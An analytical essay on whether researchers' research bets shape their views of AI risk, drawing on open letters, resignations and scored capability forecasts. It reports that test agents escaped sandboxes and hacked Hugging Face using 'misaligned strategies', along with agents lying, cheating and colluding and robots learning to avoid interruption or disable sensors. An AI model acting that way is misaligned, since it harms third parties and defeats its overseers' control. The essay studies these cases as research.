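LeCun was the only holdout in 2023. The heads of large AI companies signed that year but not in 2025, though they hadn't changed their architecture or, as far as anyone can tell, decided that AI was safe. The first letter named a priority, while the second asked for a ban on their own work. They may have declined out of self-interest, or for the reason Amodei gives, that a ban would leave authoritarian countries to carry on alone. Whether someone led a company predicted whether they signed the second letter better than their research bet did.

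### When the bosses sign

In July 2026, employees of the leading labs published another statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked because they thought the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results (text reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

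*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list, saved on the day the list appeared, with 1,134 names. Comparing that number with the previous autumn's count shows that a signature count means little by itself.

| Employer | Call for a prohibition, 2025 | Call for the ability to slow down, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 533 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 330 |
| Google | 5 (Google DeepMind only) | 191 |
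| Meta | 0 | 62 |

Fear of AI at Anthropic did not grow as much as the number of signatures, which rose ninetyfold in nine months. Some of the increase may reflect alarm at faster progress, but the later request was also much milder, and signing it was safe. Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, all signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. An engineer who agreed with it risked nothing, and one who disagreed may have felt some pressure to sign. Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the total, signed anonymously.

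All four companies build LLMs, so architecture can't explain why Anthropic supplied nearly nine times as many signatures as Meta, which employs far more people. Recruitment probably explains part of the difference. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) found that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and many belonged to the effective altruism movement. The company had grown to more than 5,000 people by November, so the July signers were roughly a tenth of its staff. One signer, Jacob Coxon, resigned two months later. A count by employer in October would have missed him, even though he had become more outspoken.

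Companies also choose which letters to sign. Shortly before "Pacing the Frontier", Anthropic was conspicuously absent from an open letter supporting open models, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted. Three days later it published its own position, with Amodei warning about authoritarian governments having powerful models and about cyberattacks and biological attacks. Anthropic sells access to models it keeps private, so its convictions and its business interests both gave it reason not to sign, and the missing signature can't show which mattered more.

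### A letter that unites opponents

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 letter, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, using safety as a brand, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying in its own interest. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers, in a separate announcement, accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signers within a week.

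The launch-day list on the website of *The MisAnthropic Statement* includes people with widely different research bets and views of risk. Gary Marcus wants neurosymbolic AI, and Paul Rosenbloom co-created Soar, a long-running attempt to model the mind with symbols and rules. Judea Pearl won the Turing Award for work on probability and causation. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which builds LLMs. Dylan Hadfield-Menell has worked with Russell on machines that let people switch them off.

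The coalition's members have sharply different opinions about the danger of AI. Nate Soares thinks superintelligence built by anything like current methods would kill everyone. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models that some safety researchers would rather keep private. Constantin quotes the organiser, Dan Hendrycks, as saying that the members "disagree on almost everything".

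They could sign the same text because it contains several complaints, and each signer needed to agree with only one. Soares can object to the race, Verdon to the lobbying and Marcus to the branding. A signature therefore does not show whether a scientist wants AI stopped or sped up. The absences are no easier to interpret. Hinton, Bengio and Russell had signed both earlier letters, and LeCun had called Amodei "deluded" the month before, yet none of the four was on the launch-day list.

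## Which came first, the bet or the risk view

If research bets produce views of AI risk, we would expect scientists to make their bets before forming those views, and those who switch to another kind of AI to revise their view of the danger soon afterwards. Researchers can test this with dated papers, essays and resignations, but not with a one-time survey.

Dates can rule out a cause more easily than they can establish one. A fear that someone expressed in 2015 can't have come from a company they founded in 2016, but an older belief may have produced both. A publication date also shows only that the author held the view by then, and they may have held it privately for years.

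| | Statements about risk | Research bet | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Thesis, 2008; interview, 2011 | Thesis, 2008; DeepMind, 2010 | They appeared together |
| Sam Altman | Essays, early 2015 | OpenAI, December 2015; first GPT model, June 2018 | Risk view |
| Dario Amodei | Comments on Altman's drafts, early 2015; safety paper, June 2016 | Speech-recognition paper, December 2015; Anthropic, 2021 | Too close to tell |
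| Yann LeCun | Essay, September 2019 | Keynote on predictive learning, December 2016; architecture paper, June 2022 | Broad bet, then risk view, then detailed design |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Remarks on control, November 2015; public alarm, May 2023 | Paper on analogue hardware, December 2022 | New technical view, then alarm |
| Yoshua Bengio | Pause letter, March 2023 | First sketch of a safe design, May 2023; LawZero, June 2025 | Risk view |
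| Gary Marcus | Essay, 2013; book, 2019; Senate testimony, May 2023 | Book arguing for symbols, 2001 | Bet |

### Early views of risk

Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, published two essays on machine intelligence in early 2015, which *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reproduces in full. In the first, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued, much as Stuart Russell does, that such a machine wouldn't have to be evil to be dangerous, because people might be in the way of its goals. In the second, he asked governments to monitor the groups closest to building one and suggested requiring human approval for each round of self-improvement.

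Sam Altman feared AI before he decided to build it. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, which came out in their later lawsuit, he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so somebody other than Google should do it first. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports that he told a conference in June that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. OpenAI did not exist yet. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), dated 17 December, describes it as newly announced.

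One reader of the reposted essays said that Altman had no personal stake in AGI when he wrote them. That is mostly right, since he hadn't yet founded his laboratory and can't have been advertising it. But he did run Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and he recommended generous research funding for groups that complied with his proposed rules.

The first essay also contains an early version of OpenAI's technical bet. Altman thought human intelligence might emerge from "a small number of algorithms operating with a lot of compute power". This belief gave him reason both to expect large networks to work and to fear that progress might suddenly become very fast. But he wasn't yet betting on language models. He said in a footnote that unsupervised learning, the family of methods that includes LLM pre-training, had been weaker than other kinds of machine learning.

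Altman thanked several people for reading his drafts, "especially Dario". Amodei was therefore discussing these dangers more than a year before he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016. That paper describes a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess, and so might learn to switch off its own camera. The example doesn't depend on language models or on the belief that larger models will be more capable.

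But Amodei was already finding evidence for scaling. In December 2015 he was the first-named author of a speech recognition paper from the Chinese company Baidu, in which the error rate fell by about 40% with each tenfold increase in training data. He has since traced his faith in scaling to that period, but the paper is better evidence because he wrote it at the time. His concern about safety and his belief in scaling appeared too close together to tell which came first. He was concerned about safety before he joined OpenAI in 2016 and later co-founded Anthropic, so the concern can't have come from either employer.

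In an interview, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked about extinction soon after human-level AI, he suggested "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* dates the interview to 2011, a year after he and his colleagues formed the company, so it does not establish another case of fear before commitment.

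Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, is more useful. In it he defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and warned that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power. The warning follows almost directly from the definition, since a machine that achieves goals better than people do in every environment would be likely to prevail when its goals conflicted with theirs. The definition also suggests a research programme of training one agent on many tasks, as DeepMind did with video games. His theory of intelligence therefore seems to have led to both his research bet and his fear.

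Legg also said in 2011 that an abstract analysis of AI safety would be "very shaky" until researchers had a concrete understanding of AGI. He took this as a reason for humility about a danger he ranked first. LeCun makes nearly the same point when he compares AI safety to turbojet safety in 1920, but he concludes that it is too early to worry.

LeCun's calm about AI risk is older than his design, his company and his campaign against LLMs. In September 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador already argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, that the desire to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence. GPT-3, the first language model to impress people well beyond the field, appeared the following year. He was calm before LLMs seemed to threaten anyone, so his low opinion of them can't have been the original reason.

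In the online debate that followed the essay, LeCun told Russell that designers would have to be foolish to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. His 2022 architecture paper included a fixed cost function that could hold such safeguards, so his view of risk may have influenced the design. But in a December 2016 keynote, he had already described an agent that plans with an internal simulator of the world. The most likely explanation is again a common cause, his long-held belief that intelligence is mainly prediction and that designers supply the goals separately.

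### When the technical evidence changed

Hinton's change of mind in 2023 is the clearest case of technical evidence altering someone's view of risk. He had been studying analogue hardware, which could run neural networks on much less electricity than digital chips. Every analogue chip is slightly different, so connection strengths learned on one won't work on another. In December 2022 he called this "mortal computation", because what a network has learned is lost when its hardware fails.

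The comparison led Hinton to see an advantage of the digital approach that he had underrated. A thousand identical digital models can each study different material and then average the changes to their connections, so that every copy learns what the others learned. Two people, or two analogue chips, have to teach each other by example. Hinton has estimated that a sentence carries about 100 bits. A model with a trillion connections of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, which would take 160 billion sentences to pass on in speech, or about 25,000 years at one sentence every five seconds. Most of those bits are not separate pieces of knowledge, a weakness this count shares with LeCun's byte count, but even if 99% of them are redundant, passing on the rest would take about 250 years.

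Geoffrey Hinton concluded that digital models might soon be more intelligent than people, and resigned from Google in May 2023. He told the New York Times that he had previously thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more. He said he left so he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted responsibly.

The record partly supports the suspicion that Hinton, then 75, had been worried for years and finally felt free to say so. In a New Yorker article in November 2015, he said that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, and that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. He was already pessimistic about control, then, and what he later revised was the timing. As a hypothetical example, if he raised his estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2035 from 2% to 50%, and kept 30% for misalignment and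 30% for failed containment, his estimate of the risk by 2035 would rise 25-fold, from 0.18% to 4.5%, even though his view of how controllable AI is hadn't changed.

Bengio changed his mind in the same months. In March 2023 he signed a letter that asked labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months. In July he told a US Senate subcommittee that he used to expect human-level AI in a few decades to a century, and now thought it could take a few years to a couple of decades. He had published a first sketch of a safer, non-agentic "AI scientist" in May, two years before he launched LawZero. This order fits his own account that alarm led to the research programme.

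In 2021, however, Bengio and his colleagues had introduced generative flow networks, which learn to propose many good explanations in proportion to how plausible each one is. Scientist AI depends on a similar ability. His alarm seems to have given him a new purpose for methods he already liked, which is a weaker claim than saying it made him choose them.

### When only one of them changed

Marcus has made the same bet since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, which argued that minds need symbols as well as networks, but his emphasis on risk has shifted at least twice. In a 2013 New Yorker essay, he took the long-term threat from superintelligent machines seriously. In *Rebooting AI* (2019), he and Ernest Davis advised anyone worried about a robot attack to close the door, because robots were bad at opening doors. In 2023, he signed the pause letter and called for AI regulation in testimony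 to the Senate.

Marcus's research bet stayed the same while his view of AI risk changed, so the bet can't by itself explain the change. By 2023, millions of people had begun using chatbots that he considered unreliable. His opinion of the technology hadn't improved, and he wrote that March that the risk from AI was not the same as the risk from AGI. The spread of a product can therefore raise someone's concern even if their view of its architecture stays the same.

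By contrast, DeepMind changed its architecture but kept its concern about risk. In its early years it trained game-playing agents by reinforcement learning. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, describes a robot that gets a larger reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in, so it loses the reward. The robot may then learn to stay indoors, which its owner never intended. The paper shows how to change some learning methods so that interruptions don't affect what the agent learns to prefer.

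The company now makes Gemini, and its 2025 safety plan is about restricting and monitoring models whose goals might differ from their developers'. The precautions have changed, but the underlying worry is still that a system will learn something in training that its makers did not intend. *Google Reshuffles AI Leadership as Jeff Dean Leaves* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis moved into a research role in August 2026. He was still warning of larger incidents in October. The concern has outlasted both the move to Gemini and Hassabis's change of role, which suggests that it comes more from the founders' theory of intelligence than from either kind of model. Another possible explanation is that a company founded by people who feared AI kept hiring people like them.

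Meta changed what it said about open models while continuing to build LLMs. In July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, Mark Zuckerberg published a letter arguing that open models would be safer because more people could inspect them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, and in August 2026 he was again promoting open models.

Commercial interest could explain these shifts, since open models helped Meta catch up and a leader gains less from giving its work away. But Zuckerberg had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would stop releasing models openly if a change in their abilities made doing so irresponsible. His caution in 2025, when he said Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, is consistent with that statement. It is harder to see what new evidence made openness attractive again in 2026, so commercial interest seems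 the better explanation overall.

LeCun kept the same position when he changed employers, which helps separate his employer's influence from his personal commitment. In March 2023, a month after Meta released its first Llama model, he told an audience at New York University that LLMs were not controllable. He was still calling them intrinsically unsafe in May 2026, after leaving to found AMI Labs, according to Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). If he had adjusted his message to suit his employer, we would expect him to have been less critical of LLMs while Meta was spending billions on them.

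This does not make him disinterested. According to the same podcast, he had no technical influence on Llama. He was already working on JEPA, a rival design, while at Meta, so his personal stake in it did not change when he changed employers.

### Broken promises and resignations

Anthropic's policy changed without any change in its architecture or its warnings. In September 2023 the company committed to pausing training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan told Time that stopping while competitors carried on would not help anyone. A month earlier, Amodei had published his long essay on the possibility of human extinction.

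We would expect this change if Anthropic were acting in its own interest, because a promise to pause only matters when the company would lose something by pausing. We would also expect it if Anthropic accepted Amodei's argument that one company's restraint achieves little. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Either its leaders had since come to believe that rivals were less likely to follow its example, or the company by then had more to lose by keeping the promise, or both.

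Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is equally hard to explain by architecture, since he had worked for two companies that build LLMs and no longer wanted to be involved with either. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, personally estimated that month that the chance of extinction within a decade was greater than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. Coxon and Hubinger both think AI could plausibly kill everyone, but they disagree about whether someone who believes this should work at Anthropic.

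David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's complaint has some support in a New York Times report, cited by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, that two employees had told executives the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly for the models to come out on time.

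On 8 October Bengio published a post urging people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. If they do, a smaller share of the remaining employees will be alarmed about AI risk, even if nobody changes their mind. For example, if 400 of a company's 1,000 employees were alarmed and half of those 400 left, the alarmed share would fall from 40% to 25% (200 of 800). Bengio has an interest in this advice because some of those who leave might go to LawZero, but he would have reason to give it anyway if he believes what he says about the companies.

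The resignations show that people's opinions affect where they work, but not how they formed those opinions. Without dated statements from before Coxon and Robinson took their jobs, outsiders can't tell whether they were already worried or became worried because of what they saw there.

### Explanations of the Hugging Face incident

Nearly everyone with a public position on AI risk has explained why agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. They were all explaining the same event, so seeing different technology can't be the reason their explanations differ.

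LeCun blamed the poorly built sandboxes and added that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Forlini points out that an OpenAI safety researcher had said much the same that week, but considered it one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world". LeCun and the researcher agree about the weakness but draw opposite conclusions from it, because LeCun assumes companies will fix it.

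People with no AI design to promote have also shared LeCun's reading. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said that the agent had done what it was asked and had "not gone rogue", but had found a way to cheat. The article appeared on 22 July, before most of the details were public. So people can reach LeCun's conclusion without a commitment to world models. A career in security may encourage it, since security specialists look for weaknesses that people have left in systems.

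Like LeCun, Marcus holds that the agents did what their makers programmed them to do rather than rebelling. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, endorses the neuroscientist Anil Seth's complaint that describing the agents as excited or desperate distracts people from lax testing. But Marcus and LeCun differ in how far they trust the companies. LeCun has "zero concerns", while Marcus called the affair a nightmare he had been warning about for three years and wanted OpenAI's management replaced.

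According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first treated the incident as mainly a security problem and later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". This looks like an admission against its own interest, because a company can repair a sandbox more easily than it can explain why its models misbehave. But the new explanation could be less embarrassing for OpenAI's management, because misalignment is a problem for the whole industry, whereas ignoring employees' warnings is a failure of particular executives.

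Safety researchers had expected something of this kind. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio explains it the same way he explains misalignment in general, saying that models pick up goals from imitating people and from rewards for results. He adds that a more capable system is better at finding ways to achieve its goals. When several agents have overlapping goals, cooperating helps each of them, so nobody has to program them to do it. He expects such behaviour to get worse unless developers change how they train the most advanced models.

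Seth's complaint is weak against this account. Bengio says that words such as "seek" and "try" are shorthand for a mechanism, and that his argument doesn't depend on the agents having experiences. He adds that his wording doesn't excuse the developers, who chose this way of building AI.

Other AI lab leaders were also alarmed. In Dublin in October, Hassabis called the year's hacking incidents "early warning shots" (The News International, *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'*, 2026). He thought current systems were too weak to cause major damage, but that bigger incidents could come within a year or two if security did not keep up. Amodei cited the incident when he asked his competitors to slow down. Ilie (2026), in *Dario Amodei, șeful Anthropic, își îndeamnă competitorii să încetinească dezvoltarea AI*, quotes him in the headline as saying that they owe it to humanity to try. Researchers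 interviewed by Huo (2026) in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* thought the leading companies were too intent on racing and were letting safety fall behind.

LeCun and Woodward say the agents pursued their assigned task, and OpenAI says the agents were misaligned. Both can be true, so much of the disagreement is only apparent. For example, if a homeowner asks a builder to get a planning permit as fast as possible and the builder bribes an official, the builder has done what the homeowner asked, but by unacceptable means.

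Researchers could test the remaining disagreement by giving the same agents equally hard tasks inside a properly sealed environment and watching whether they keep looking for a way out. If they do, LeCun's remedy would have prevented the damage in July, but Bengio's diagnosis would still be right, and security would have to improve as fast as the agents do.

LeCun's reading is also evidence against the idea that he talks about risk to promote his company. He has called LLMs intrinsically unsafe, so the incident gave him a good opportunity to say that only objective-driven AI would have behaved, but he blamed the sandboxes. Bengio's reading does point towards his own research, as the interest route would predict, but he had been explaining misalignment the same way before the incident. Of all these speakers, only OpenAI is known to have revised its first explanation. The others fitted the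 incident into a view they already held, which could mean either that they were biased or that their view was correct.

### Counting the cases

The table below lists each case under the route it supports best. Altman and Bengio appear twice because Altman's first essay contains both his fear and the beginnings of his bet, and Bengio's alarm followed from new evidence and then led to new research.

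| Route | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Hinton, Bengio (his alarm in 2023) | 2 |
| Interest | Meta, Anthropic | 2 |
| Habit of thought | None | 0 |
| Reverse causation and selection | Altman, Amodei, Bengio (his research since 2023), Coxon, Robinson | 5 |
| Common cause | Altman, Legg, LeCun, DeepMind | 4 |

Marcus fits none of them, since his bet didn't change and no new employer or funding clearly accounts for his shift. Both entries under interest describe companies that changed a policy, not scientists who changed their estimate of the danger. In both entries under logic, the technical discovery was that existing methods worked better than expected. None of the twelve cases involves a scientist who adopted a new architecture and then became calmer about AI.

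The zero for habit of thought reflects the method more than the people. A search for turning points will miss a habit, which forms slowly and leaves no dated document. The explanations of the Hugging Face incident are weak evidence of such habits, because the security specialist saw a security failure and the training expert saw a training failure.

The cases are also not fully independent. Amodei read Altman's drafts, so their early fears may have a single source. Hinton and Bengio are old colleagues who reacted to the same models in the same few months. Counting each pair as one case would leave even less evidence.

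News coverage distorts the sample further, because journalists are more likely to report on a researcher who resigns in protest than on an engineer who gradually stops worrying. Suppose 1,000 researchers change their minds about AI risk, half becoming more worried and half less. If journalists report on 20% of the first group and 2% of the second, readers will hear about 100 people who became more worried and 10 who became less worried, and will conclude that 91% of changes are toward more worry.

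Legg's interview shows how this works. He was one of the experts the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed about AI. Most of them found it implausible that human-level AI would cause human extinction, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. Their median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2035, seven years later than Legg's. People still quote Legg because he went on to build one of the world's leading AI laboratories. The record also omits anyone whose fear in 2011 kept them out of AI, because they made no research bet to compare with it.

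## How forecasts tied to each bet have turned out

A research bet commits its backers to predictions about what AI will and won't do, and some of these can now be checked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) links beliefs about architecture to expected dates for AGI. People who think current designs are good enough expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think it needs some new architectural ideas say the mid-2030s to the 2040s, and those who think deep learning is near its limits say the 2050s or later. LeCun doesn't fit this pattern, because he dismisses LLMs but said in 2025 that human-level AI could be five to ten years away.

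The table scores ten well-known forecasts as of December 2026. They are not a random sample, and their wording affects how they can score. A claim that LLMs will never do something can be proven wrong but not right, while a forecast with a deadline can be proven either. Someone who says "never" will therefore tend to look worse in such a table than someone who gives dates, even if both understand AI equally well.

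| Forecaster | Forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | Even a "GPT 5000" is "never going to learn" from text that an object moves with the table under it | Wrong |
| Marcus, March 2022 | "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" | Wrong |
| Marcus, May 2022 | By 2029 AI will fail at least three of five tasks, such as working as "a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen" | Open |
| LeCun, September 2023 | "Auto-Regressive LLMs can't plan" | Partly right |
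| Chollet and Knoop, June 2024 | Progress towards AGI has stalled and "new ideas are needed" | Partly right |
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI will probably arrive "during this president's term" | Open |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | Partly right |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI will emerge in "late 2026 or early 2027" | Open |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | A set of figures for 2025, including 85% on a test of software repair by the middle of the year | Partly right |
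| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026 | AI will complete software tasks of about 24 hours half the time by the end of 2026 | Right |

### Claims that language models would fall short

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object obviously moves too, but that no text in the world explains this. GPT-4 answered such questions easily when it came out 14 months later. LeCun had by then put the explanation into words himself, but models also answer correctly about versions that nobody has published, such as a saucer on a tray on a trolley. His mistake was probably to look for sentences that state the fact. Many stories mention a waiter carrying a tray of drinks across a room and handing them out, and a model predicts such sentences better if it has learned that the drinks move with the tray.

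LeCun's comparison with human learners has held up better. LeCun (2024) pointed out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and a ten-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table in one go. According to *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he asked what architecture we still lack for fully self-driving cars and domestic robots.

Waymo's driverless taxis now give more than half a million rides a week, and the company found that they are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). But in November California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, the kind of unusual situation that sceptics have long said they would fail to handle. Slow learning hasn't prevented a useful taxi, but people still learn from far less practice.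 Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million driverless miles by June, while a learner who drives for 20 hours at 30 miles an hour covers 600. Household robots lag further behind, and no service in ordinary homes compares with Waymo's.

Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine Nautilus a year before GPT-4. Reasoning models and this year's mathematical proofs have since made the headline look badly wrong. Marcus also made a more careful claim in the essay, that scaling laws are observations that might not hold forever. No result so far could refute that. Jared Kaplan's view that better algorithms account for most recent progress gives some support to Marcus's broader point that size alone isn't enough.

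Two months later Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on AGI, which Musk did not accept. Marcus listed five things AI would be unable to do in 2029: follow a film, answer questions about a novel reliably, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and convert published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. He would lose if AI managed three. Only the cooking requires a body, so he could lose even without further progress in robotics.

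In June 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop announced a $1 million prize for solving Chollet's ARC puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% at the time. Six months later, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% using a lot of computation on each puzzle. Progress had not stalled for long, but it required the new idea of training models to reason through many steps before answering.

### Whether search and checking rescue the sceptics

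On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for arguments that a computer can verify, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the proof and announced the next day that they had "full confidence" in it.

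Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*<sup>2.25</sup> operations and no fewer. Andreas Maier notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026) that many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. A system that only repeated the opinions in its training text would have been unlikely to prove those researchers wrong.

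The sceptics' best reply is that such systems are more than language models, because they also search for answers and check them. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that Lean tests whether each step follows from the definitions and earlier results, which is far stricter than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

Checking each step makes a long proof much easier to complete correctly. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time. Without a checker, it would complete a 1,000-step proof without a mistake about once in 10<sup>46</sup> attempts. With a checker that rejects each bad step immediately, it would need only about 1,100 attempts at individual steps. But a checker accepts valid steps even if they don't help complete the proof. If each of the 1,000 steps offered 100 valid options, there would be 10<sup>2000</sup>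 possible routes, so the model, or the mathematician working with it, would still have to choose a promising direction.

The reply doesn't work for every forecast. LeCun said that a text-trained model, however powerful, would never learn about his example of an object on a table, which requires no search or checker. His 2023 post about planning specified "auto-regressive" LLMs, which produce one token after another, so it allowed for systems that add search. But it made no exception for mathematics or programming, which he now treats as areas where LLMs can reason.

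Marcus has a better case, because his 2022 essay recommended combining neural networks with symbolic systems, and Lean is a symbolic system. That recommendation has held up better than his diagnosis. Chollet had the most specific position of the three, because before o3 he had already recommended using a neural network to guide a search through possible solutions.

The reply is strongest in fields where nobody can check an answer automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement that METR gave to AI models. In one, the models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, the models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because the answers are hard to score automatically.

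These weaknesses matter for another sceptical claim described by Sarma and colleagues, that current AI may be unable to invent the architecture that would replace it. If that is right, human researchers will set the pace of any change of paradigm. Otherwise, LLMs could help bring human-level AI closer even if they can't reach it themselves.

### How METR measures progress

Cotra's forecast and several others depend on METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gives each model many tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. A simplified version is

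P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If *b* is 1 and the horizon is 27 hours, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 6 hours 45 minutes, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A long horizon is therefore compatible with poor reliability.

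In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in human completion times to the analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The true value of a 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

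*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the early growth in time horizons look less impressive, but not the growth since March 2025, which began above 30 minutes.

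Results on test tasks may also carry over poorly to ordinary work. METR's own *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents do substantially worse when assessors judge the whole result than when a program scores it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's data on research tasks inside the companies. For an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious objection to reading "27 hours" as more than three days of unsupervised office work, though performance on both tests and real work could still be improving fast.

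### Dates from labs and forecasters

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast Cotra made on 14 January, shortly before METR evaluated Claude Opus 4.6. Her median for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. By March, when Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she thought her forecast "much too conservative". The November figure of 27 hours suggests that her January forecast was better than her March view, although METR had changed the tasks in between. She now works at METR, but she based the forecast on a trend and was not promoting a design.

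At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code, and added that it might be writing essentially all code within a year. That October he said the 90% figure was already true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with, but he had not limited his original forecast to those companies. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so he predicted the trend correctly but expected it too soon for the industry as a whole.

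The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much faster the work goes. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now well out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is a good reason to distrust anecdotes about productivity.

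Anthropic's forecast date for powerful AI, which Amodei calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", is only months away. The Riemann proof is evidence that AI has the required Nobel-level ability in mathematics, but METR's tests of judgement are evidence that this ability doesn't yet extend to other fields.

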